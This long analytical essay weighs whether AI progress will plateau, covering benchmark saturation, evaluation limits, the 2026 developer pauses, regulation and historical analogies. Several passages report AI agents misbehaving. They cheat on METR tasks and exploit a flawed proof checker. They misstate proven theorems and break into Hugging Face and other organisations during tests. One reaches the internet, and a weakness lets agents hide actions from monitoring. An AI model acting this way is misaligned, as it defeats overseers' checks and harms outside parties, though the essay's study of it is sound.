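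Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, leans towards the second case in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to surpass people at engineering large computing systems within a few years, and thinks it reasonable that AI will automate pretraining research for the current class of models in two to three years. This would make experiments much easier, but he doubts it would make models fundamentally different.

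Easier experiments should still help people with unusual ideas. Today, researchers need considerable engineering skill to test a new architecture at a useful size. Lambert himself expects good ideas to become more valuable relative to good execution. A person might supply the new concept and leave the months of programming to AI, so AI that couldn't invent its successor might still greatly shorten the search for the missing idea. We can't infer how much shorter the search would be from METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, because that finding concerns progress on well-specified tasks.

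### Many systems could get around the limit

The second reply is that no single system has to be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues think a large group of human-level systems might reach superintelligence together, even if every member had hit the abstraction barrier. They point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

Running many AI systems helps most when each has some chance of success. If one system has a 1% chance of solving a problem, at least one of a thousand independent systems will almost certainly solve it. If the chance is zero because every system lacks a necessary concept, a million will fail too. Human history falls between these extremes. No one person could have got from the physics of 1600 to relativity, but a long line of people did, each adding a little to what others had written down. Groups of AI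 systems could do the same if their members can form at least small new concepts and pass them on.

Copies of one model may be too similar to achieve much more as a group than they could individually, though this is an open research question. Human organisations benefit both from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's AI groups mostly gain from working in parallel, and often specialise only because somebody gave each copy a different prompt.

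However, the group may not need new concepts for most of its work. Engineering, medicine and administration consist largely of applying known concepts well, and superintelligence as defined here only has to surpass large organisations across a very broad range of tasks. The abstraction barrier could therefore stop AI from starting a scientific revolution without preventing superintelligence. For the remaining problems, AI might have to form concepts from sensor data and test them in the physical world. The pace of experiments would limit progress on those problems but wouldn't stop it.

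### How a plateau might end

Byrnes expects that once AI built on a new paradigm can do anything important, getting from there to superintelligence will take perhaps dozens or hundreds of person-years of research, compared with the millions that others assume. A company with 1,000 researchers could do 200 person-years of work in about ten weeks, if they could all work in parallel.

The human brain makes this somewhat plausible. Our ancestors' brains were much like ours long before anyone wrote a book or built an engine, so a good general learning method can apparently go a very long way without a redesign. AlphaZero's quick mastery of chess also suggests this.

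But chess has fixed rules and gives a clear result after every game. A new kind of AI would have to learn many skills with slower feedback, and some of its training might depend on real experiments or robots. The present paradigm took years to develop, from Google researchers' introduction of the transformer in 2017 to GPT-4 in 2023, with a long series of increasingly large training runs in between. Byrnes's estimate is right only if the next paradigm needs much less of this work.

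After a plateau, developers would at least have far more hardware for testing new ideas. If the world's computing power grew by 50% a year for five years, it would end up 7.6 times as large. Developers could then try a promising method at full scale within months, which the inventors of the transformer could not do. The best capability scores would stay flat until the method worked better than existing models, so the plateau could end with very little warning.

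## Can AI keep improving once people cannot judge its work?

A full-scale test of a new method helps only if developers can tell whether the resulting model is better than the old one. Reinforcement learning depends on the same kind of judgement, repeated millions of times. If high scores no longer go to the best work, training reinforces whatever behaviour earns them instead.

Judges can make random mistakes or shared ones. Random mistakes increase the number of judgments needed to make progress. If each judge picks the better of two results 90% of the time, the majority of three independent judges will be right 97% of the time. If each is right only 55% of the time, it takes about 270 judges for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Shared mistakes are worse because adding judges doesn't remove them. If every judge prefers confident answers to correct ones, training a model on more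 of their judgments only makes it more confident.

People can often recognise work that is better than they could do themselves, so they won't suddenly lose the ability to evaluate AI when it overtakes them. They can judge work further beyond their own ability in some tasks than in others.

### A proof and a business strategy

A formal proof is about the easiest kind of work to judge, since the proof checker Lean can check it equally well whether a student or a superintelligence wrote it. But a valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open problems, found that models sometimes added an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem.

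Suppose an AI recommends a five-year business strategy. The company can try it only once, and the outcome will also depend on luck and competitors. If the AI's strategies succeed 60% of the time and ordinary ones 50%, nearly 400 companies would have to try each kind before anyone could be reasonably sure of the difference. A developer that trained a new model every six months would have trained ten by the time the first results arrived.

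The developer could instead use a quicker measure, such as first-year sales or the opinion of experienced managers. But an AI trained on first-year sales may learn to set prices so low that the company goes bankrupt in year three, and one trained on managers' opinions may learn to write plans that managers like, whether or not they work.

Most research combines work that software can verify with work that it can't. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), teams of AI agents shared their finished programs and their ideas about what to try next. A verifier could check the programs, but the ideas only got a review and a label such as "promising" or "dead-end". Even in mathematics, most proofs are written in ordinary language and need a human reader. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own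 research and published referee reports on the answers.

### Tests that wear out

Developers mostly measure progress with benchmarks, which now quickly become too easy to be useful. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared that part saturated. The later score was on a corrected version, which fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so even specialists struggle to write good tests at this level.

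Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest level reached and the differences between them could be due to chance. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the 60 were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated, as were those with more questions.

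Tests with more questions can distinguish more reliably between models with similar scores. On a test with 100 questions, scores of 95% and 99% could easily differ by chance, even though the second model made only a fifth as many mistakes. With 1,000 questions, the same difference would be clear. Saturation can also mean that models have mastered a task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Developers then can't use the test to find what to improve next.

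Tests can still provide some information after models reach near-perfect scores on them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) had an AI judge compare how two models reached the same correct answers, and used the comparisons to predict their scores on harder questions. This cut the prediction error to about a fifth of what it was with the saturated scores alone. But the method underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025, which solved problems in a new way, so it might fail when another new kind of AI appears.

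METR designed its time horizon measure to avoid saturation by using tasks of very different lengths, but by May 2026 the best models had reached 16 hours, the limit of what those tasks could reliably measure. In June, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model that solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 and cheats on 30 would have a success rate of 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

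METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. The leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. So the 16-hour limit came from the old tasks, not the models.

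The new tests also include work that requires judgement, and the models did much worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This gap may have been there all along, because METR's earlier tasks were unusually tidy. METR rated their "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' 2025 commentary *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly criticizes benchmarks in general because they need tasks that a program can mark as right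 or wrong, which excludes much of real work. It also points out that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

### How self-improvement could stall or degenerate

Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind argue that recursive self-improvement may stall or degenerate unless evaluation can improve as quickly as the AI does. It would stall if tests could no longer show which of two systems is better, and degenerate if they scored the worse one higher, because each generation would then build on the mistakes of the last.

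More powerful AI makes the second outcome more likely. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets full marks. If a developer keeps the best of 10 attempts, there is a 1% chance that at least one exploited the flaw. With 10,000 attempts, this is almost certain. A test that was good enough for a weak system can therefore fail for a strong one.

Genewein and colleagues add that people design automatic evaluators around the behaviour they expect, so the evaluators mostly fail to detect anything else. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents did this mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

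The DeepMind report also describes a case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a fault in the automatic proof checker, and others then used it to get credit for problems they hadn't solved. Some agents objected without being told to, warning the others, trying to alert the organisers and finally staging a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. This happened in mathematics, the field with the best automatic checks, so automatic checking alone doesn't protect a field from such cheating.

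### Reed's "Goodhart singularity"

Tom Reed, who doubts that simulations can replace practice in the real world, thinks the evaluation problem would also mislead automated researchers. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed predicts that automated researchers confined to a data centre would produce a "Goodhart Singularity", in which scores rise sharply but ability outside the laboratory does not.

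Reed's example comes from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI also found the opposite error, tests that rejected correct solutions, in many of the problems that models often failed. If graders make such mistakes in programming, Reed asks, how could an AI know from a test score that it had made its successor better at winning elections?

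He applies the same objection to the idea that automated researchers could invent a superb general learning method first and apply it to real work later. To choose between two learning methods, the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to test them on. This is another reason he thinks AI needs wide use by customers, whose money and complaints provide the missing signal.

Reed's argument is weakest in assuming an isolated data centre. AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, and nothing forces them to cut their researchers off from those users' feedback. If a new learning method worked faster than the old one on fifty unrelated skills, it would probably work faster on the fifty-first too. The argument is stronger for abilities whose results take years to appear, because even millions of users can't say today whether a five-year plan will work.

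### Four proposed remedies

One remedy is to let AI write the tests. In a setter-solver loop, one system invents problems that another can only just solve, so the difficulty rises with the solver's ability. This should work well when a program can confirm the answers. Otherwise, the setter has to recognize a good answer, which is the original problem, and METR's failed attempt to get useful evaluations from models suggests that models can't yet do this well. Genewein and colleagues also mention testing how well a model compresses large amounts of varied data, which is equivalent to predicting it. This needs no human grader, but a model can predict well and still make bad decisions.

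Contests between AI systems don't need an answer key. A system that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength, which is how AlphaZero went far beyond human chess players. The rules of chess decide who won, but in a debate about business strategy, a person or another AI has to pick the winner and may pick the more persuasive side instead of the correct one. A new system can also beat the latest one but lose to an older one, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a series of wins doesn't always mean the systems are improving.

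The DeepMind researchers also suggest giving AI open-ended goals, such as general scientific progress, that would be hard to reach without general intelligence. A working battery or a drug that cures patients is harder to fake than a test score. But the researchers acknowledge that such successes are rare, so feedback would be slow and noisy. An AI that made one important discovery a year would learn very little about which of its thousands of decisions that year had been good.

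AI could also help human judges by looking for mistakes, explaining difficult steps or breaking a large question into smaller ones. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an AI agent drafted a piece of mathematics in enough detail for AI to formalise it. The draft cost $70 and took two hours of computing and a day of human review, whereas people had needed about five days to write their own version. AI reviewers checked the draft but missed many mistakes that only the human expert noticed. Even if the AI had written the draft instantly, the day of review would have limited the speedup to about five times.

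The agent in that experiment reviewed its own work, and models are reportedly worse at finding their own mistakes than those of other models. Models from different developers should therefore be better reviewers. An agent's own notes can also reveal cheating. *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes a self-improving research agent, reports four cases in which agents exploited flawed scoring. In two of them, the agents' notes described the exploit before the operator found it in the scores. But reviewers can still share blind spots or collude, and agents might stop writing such notes if training penalised them for doing so.

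None of these remedies works for every kind of task, but together they could postpone the problem considerably. The five-year strategy remains the hardest case. AI can check the strategy's arithmetic, challenge its assumptions and compare it with past cases, but these checks don't show how customers will react in year four.

### A plateau in some abilities but not others

If evaluation doesn't improve much, progress will probably depend on how each kind of work gets its feedback.

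| Work | What provides the verdict | Likely course |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, games, faster programs | A program, usually within hours | Fast progress, far beyond human ability |
| Written proofs, software for customers, research papers | Human reviewers, within days or months | Slowdown, as reviewers become the scarce input |
| Business strategy, research direction, public policy | Events, after years | Possible plateau near the limit of what people can judge |

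General ability could therefore plateau while AI improved rapidly in mathematics and programming. Such AI would be very useful and would keep making AI software more efficient. But it wouldn't be superintelligent in the sense used here, because running a large organisation involves a lot of work from the bottom row.

The plateau would not happen if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to tasks people cannot check. To test this, researchers could take two copies of the same model and give one much more reinforcement learning, only on mathematics and programming. Both copies would then answer several hundred questions about real decisions in other fields, such as which of two products sold better or which of two research projects led to something useful. The outcomes would have to date from after the models' training data ended, so that neither copy could have learned them in training.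 To test judgment of five-year strategies without waiting years for the results, researchers could use models trained only on text from before about 2015, if they could keep later information out.

If the copy with extra training did better than its twin on the decisions, and its lead grew with the amount of training, that would be good evidence that the skill carries over. The evidence would be stronger if the copy also beat experienced managers and scientists on the same decisions. If the copy improved greatly at mathematics but did no better than its twin on the decisions, developers would have to wait for real-world feedback in each such field.

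## Will companies, governments or the public stop it?

The other obstacles would slow AI regardless of what its developers want, but developers can also slow it on purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so for weeks at a time in the second half of 2026. A pause lasting years would probably need a binding law, an agreement between the United States and China, or a severe accident.

### The pauses of 2026

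| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models close to release | 2 weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
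| OpenAI, September | Training and most internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, October | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | It did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, repaired the flaws they found, and ended its September pause in training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At the capability index's recent pace, even a complete stop of 11 days would reduce progress by only about half a point.

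The pause was short because it had a specific cause that engineers could fix, and because OpenAI itself decided when the fixes were good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

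Anthropic's November delay in training its new model is meant to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. No incident caused the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards still fall short in January, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

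techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original starting date or the new one, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule. But the article accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, because it had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Even a real six-week delay may matter very little, since research and other training continue in the meantime. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a median estimate of only 2–3 days' delay to dangerous capabilities, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

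Lifland expects waiting periods to slow AI more. Anthropic is experimenting with a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

A waiting period slows research most when AI is improving fastest. If AI doubles the speed of research every year, researchers who have to use models from 75 days ago will work about 13% more slowly. If the speed doubles every three months, they will work more than 40% more slowly. The waiting period also sets a minimum time for each round of AI improving AI, which prevents the most extreme kind of acceleration.

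### How long one side can hold back

The DeepMind researchers think economic and military competition is the main force against a slowdown. Each country has reason to fear what happens if it slows down and the others don't.

A developer acting alone can delay AI progress by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose that lead is six months. If the developer stops, the rival catches up in six months. If it slows to half speed, the rival needs a year to catch up, but the developer makes only six months of progress in that time instead of twelve. In both cases, the most advanced AI ends up six months behind where it would have been, and its progress then depends on how fast the rival moves.

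Leads in AI appear to be short. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

A slowdown could last longer if the rival depends on copying the leader, or if export limits keep the rival short of chips. It would be shorter if the rival stole the leader's model, so better security also lets a company slow down for longer.

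Companies could avoid the problem by slowing down together. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But a court might treat competitors who agree to limit their progress as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

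### What the law might require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a possible American law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, submit it to outside tests, and let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit speed directly, through a waiting period and a power to block models whose safeguards don't match their abilities.

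Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Officials can measure computing power more easily than safety, but such a limit slows harmless research along with dangerous research. Amodei's approach aims at dangerous models, but it requires someone to judge whether a model is safe, which gets harder as AI surpasses its human judges.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improve, so AI would deliberately be held at a plateau if those methods stopped improving. UA.News reports that OpenAI would track a model's intelligence by how well it predicts text, but the company's chief scientist admits that companies calculate this measure differently. It could also miss abilities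 that come from reinforcement learning or from groups of agents. The proposal does not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

States such as California have led AI regulation in the United States so far. Lotz reports that Amodei wants any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. The main federal step has been the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement with no legal force in which President Trump and six technology companies endorsed internal controls and outside auditors. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States had to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully, but he rejected "anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

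Trump's party lost ground in the November elections, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions. But Trump can veto a bill until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress. A strict federal law before then would therefore require him to change his mind or many Republicans to vote against him.

### Talks between the United States and China

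In September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 19 November, Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

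These agreements might prevent an accident or a misunderstanding, but none of them limits how fast either country develops AI. The two sides also remain divided over chips. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while still restricting its access to advanced chips, and China may see this as an attempt to preserve the American lead. An agreement to limit training in both countries would have to offer China something in return, such as better access to chips or a share in the benefits of American AI.

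### The argument over slowing down

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he has called for an extra year or two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. He also describes the harm delay could do. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

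Lifland and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, they would resume research as slowly as they could without letting China overtake the United States. They think an AI that people can't control could do irreversible harm, so they would delay the benefits of AI until developers know how to build it safely.

Other critics suspect the companies' motives. UA.News reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, says a slower pace would help the leading developers financially, because each new model costs more than the last. Self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of a proposed law, but it isn't evidence about whether the risks are real.

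Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous the next few generations of AI will be and what researchers could do with more time. If another two years would greatly reduce the chance of disaster, the delay might prevent far more deaths than it causes. If safety researchers mostly need more advanced models to study, or if less careful developers take the lead, the delay could cause deaths without making anyone safer.

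### Technologies that people held back

People have held back some technologies for decades. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, many countries banned cloning babies, and nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned one since. But human cloning was easy to give up. Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, few people wanted a cloned child, and a country that banned cloning lost no wealth or military power. AI would be harder to give up because it already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year.

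The pauses of 2026 are more like the one in 1974, when biologists suspended some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. They resumed most of that work after agreeing on safety rules at a conference in 1975. Like the AI companies, they had stopped to make the work safer, not to end it.

Nuclear power is the best example of a valuable technology that stopped growing. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators approved no new reactors until 2012. Germany sped up the closure of its plants after the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The world's reactors produced about 2,660 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2006 and didn't exceed that until 2024, even though there was no worldwide ban.

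However, accidents were only part of the reason nuclear power slowed. In the United States, rising costs and weaker growth in demand had already reduced orders for reactors before 1979. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead, so they had less to lose than a country would if it gave up advanced AI while its rivals kept it. And China built more than 40 reactors after Fukushima, so even a disaster that changes policy in some countries may not stop the others.

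In the AI incidents of 2026, agents broke into computer systems, and the developers responded with pauses of a few weeks. An accident that killed thousands of people could bring a strict law quickly, especially if investigators traced it to a developer's carelessness. If a hostile country had used AI to cause the deaths, governments might instead speed up their own AI work for defence. Public pressure would also have to last, because a law passed in alarm can be weakened a few years later.

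### Enforcing a limit as training gets cheaper

Compliance with arms control treaties depends heavily on inspection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly kept a large weapons programme. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

An agreement on AI would probably start with chips, because few factories can make the best ones and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would need a register of chip owners, access to data centres, the power to shut them down, and a way to tell a training run from ordinary use without learning trade secrets. Algorithms are much harder to control, since a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips and send the results anywhere in seconds.

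Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on the size of training runs every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient annually, a training run after five years would match one 243 times its size today (3⁵). To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the permitted size to a third every year.

More people would also be able to break the rules. The table shows how the cost of a training run that needs $1 billion today would fall if hardware kept improving 1.5-fold a year.

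| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after 5 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | $17 million |
| 3-fold | $540,000 |
| 6-fold | $17,000 |

The top row is closest to what has happened in small models, and may be a better guide if the limit also slows research. If the forbidden training run cost $17 million, thousands of companies and universities could afford it, and at $17,000 so could many individuals. A limit on the size of training runs might therefore hold back the leading companies for several years, but a longer plateau would also require controlling research on algorithms.

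## How could a plateau be told from a slowdown while it is happening?

A legal limit on training would be public from the first day. The other obstacles would appear only as weaker results, and at first a plateau and a slowdown would look much alike. Suppose a new leading model comes out every three months, the capability index normally rises 15 points a year, and individual models typically score about 2.5 points above or below the trend. Six months after a change, the 95% margin of error on the measured pace would be about 14 points a year, so even a complete stop would be barely detectable. After a year the margin would be about 6 points, just enough to tell a stop from a halving of the pace. After two years it would be about 2.5 points, so growth of two points a year would still look like a stop.

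### Why early growth doesn't reveal the ceiling

The simplest curve that levels off is the logistic curve. If N is the present level, K the ceiling and g the growth rate at the start,

growth rate = g × (1 − N/K).

The growth rate is still 90% of its initial value at 10% of the ceiling, and falls to half by 50%. The table shows the length in hours of a time horizon that starts at one hour and initially doubles every four months, under two different ceilings and with no ceiling.

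| Month | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 24 | 39 | 62 | 64 |
| 36 | 84 | 408 | 512 |
| 48 | 98 | 1,344 | 4,096 |

The two ceilings differ by a factor of 20, but after a year the two time horizons differ by only 6%. Even after two years, the lower curve is less than three months behind the higher one. Real measurements are far too imprecise to detect a 6% difference. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than sixfold depending on how METR counted cheating.

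*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) found that such curves often fit past data very well but predict the future poorly, unless the data cover both sides of the turning point. The growth phase contains little information about the damping, the N/K in the formula. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a plain-language account, adds that the damping needn't follow the logistic formula and may have no effect for years, then start suddenly. For example, if early buyers of a new product have different motives from everybody else, early sales can't show how many people will eventually buy it. Similarly, test scores from 2026 would contain no sign of a chip shortage in 2029.

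Forecasters do better once growth has begun to slow. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* found that the first 10 days of case reports fit both exponential growth and much slower growth. With 20 days of reports, exponential growth no longer fit, even though the peak was still about three weeks away. But that outbreak produced new reports every day, whereas AI developers produce only a handful of record-setting models a year.

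Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. Growth on the fitted curve began to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour, so the implied ceiling was probably only a few hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, and Todd puts its time horizon at 14 hours.

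Much of the error comes from how Ge and colleagues fitted their curve. They minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself, whereas METR fits its trend to the horizon's logarithm. Without the logarithm, an error of 20 minutes counts the same for a model that manages two-second tasks as for one that manages three-hour tasks, so a few recent models determine almost the whole curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't rule out either kind of growth, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

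The second model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic model and one for reasoning. Each new technology keeps the total growing while the previous one levels off. The basic model's curve reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to reach its own in June 2026. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. In METR's results of November 2026, the length of tasks that AI can complete was doubling every 3.6 months, so there is no sign of flattening yet, at least on work that a program can mark.

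An uneven measure of progress can also produce a false slowdown. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. An AI whose ability rose at a steady rate would move quickly through the easier range and then appear to slow down.

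Most statistical work has looked for acceleration rather than a slowdown. Epoch AI's study of whether progress had accelerated compared eight growth curves. None was S-shaped, and the five curved ones could bend only upwards. Ho and colleagues tested their index on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Detecting it that quickly meant raising a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace hadn't changed. They didn't test slowdowns, but a halving should be harder to detect than a doubling because it changes the slope only half as much.

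### The record of predicted walls

In March 2022, Gary Marcus argued for adding rules and symbols to neural networks in an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March. GPT-4 was far more capable than its predecessors but still invented facts. So Marcus was right that larger networks would keep making mistakes, but wrong if he meant that progress would stop.

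In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were disappointing the leading companies. The reports were probably correct. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released three months later, was very large and expensive and only modestly better than earlier models. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September. As Todd points out, people were talking about a pretraining wall at about the time Epoch AI's index began to rise faster. Ho and colleagues calculate that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress.

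GPT-5's lukewarm reception in August 2025 started another round of plateau predictions, and OpenAI's best index score has risen by 17 points since. The fourth round came in February 2026 with an S-curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts that curve at the top of a list of premature forecasts, ahead of official projections that kept expecting solar power's growth to level off the following year.

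Researchers have found a way round each obstacle so far, sometimes before outsiders had heard of it, but this is weak evidence that they always will. If each of the four predictions had a one-in-three chance of being right, all four would fail about 20% of the time (0.67⁴). The predictions also weren't independent, since all of them came while spending on hardware was growing about 2.5-fold a year. That spending paid for the search for workarounds, and it probably can't keep growing so fast into the 2030s.

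For people who distrust every model of AI progress, Astral Codex Ten suggests a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, under which a trend that has lasted T years has a chance of

t / (T + t)

of ending within the next t years. Counting from 2019, AI's trend has lasted seven years, so the chance that it ends within two is 2/9, or 22%. The rule is very sensitive to the starting date. Counting from April 2024, when the index last changed pace, the chance is 43%. The next change could also be another acceleration.

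### Technologies that flattened

Processor clock speeds are the best-known case of a trend that stopped. Intel's fastest chips went from 200 megahertz in 1995 to 3,800 in 2004, a 19-fold increase. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6,200 megahertz, only 1.6 times as fast. Heat limited further increases. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and for decades each generation of smaller transistors had run at a lower voltage. By about 2005, engineers couldn't lower the voltage much further without current leaking through transistors that were switched off.

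Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead, and later built AI chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Computation per dollar kept rising. Somebody who measured progress by clock speed would have seen a plateau, even though growth in useful work at most slowed, mainly in programs that couldn't divide their work among processors.

Intel's engineers could see a limit coming before progress in chips slowed. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger, then a senior executive there, warned that if trends continued, chips would soon give off as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. Reasoning from the cause of a limit, as he did, is much more reliable than fitting a curve to past progress.

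Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster for economic reasons. Cruising speeds nearly tripled between the DC-3 of 1936 and the Boeing 707 of 1958, but today's airliners fly no faster than the 707. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but few airlines could make money from it. Manufacturers improved safety, fuel use and the cost of a seat instead. AI would reach a similar plateau if a more capable model were possible but nobody wanted to pay for it.

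AI has stalled twice. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to British research funders that programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because there were too many possibilities to search. Britain cut most of its AI funding, and the American defence research agency also made cuts. The second "AI winter" began in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, broke easily and cost too much to keep up to date. Researchers carried on with narrower problems such as speech recognition and chess.

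A shortage of data or computing power can look just like a missing idea, sometimes for decades. Researchers had popularised backpropagation, the method that still trains neural networks, by 1986. Its great success in image recognition came in 2012, when they had far more data and computing power. Between those dates, many people thought AI lacked an idea.

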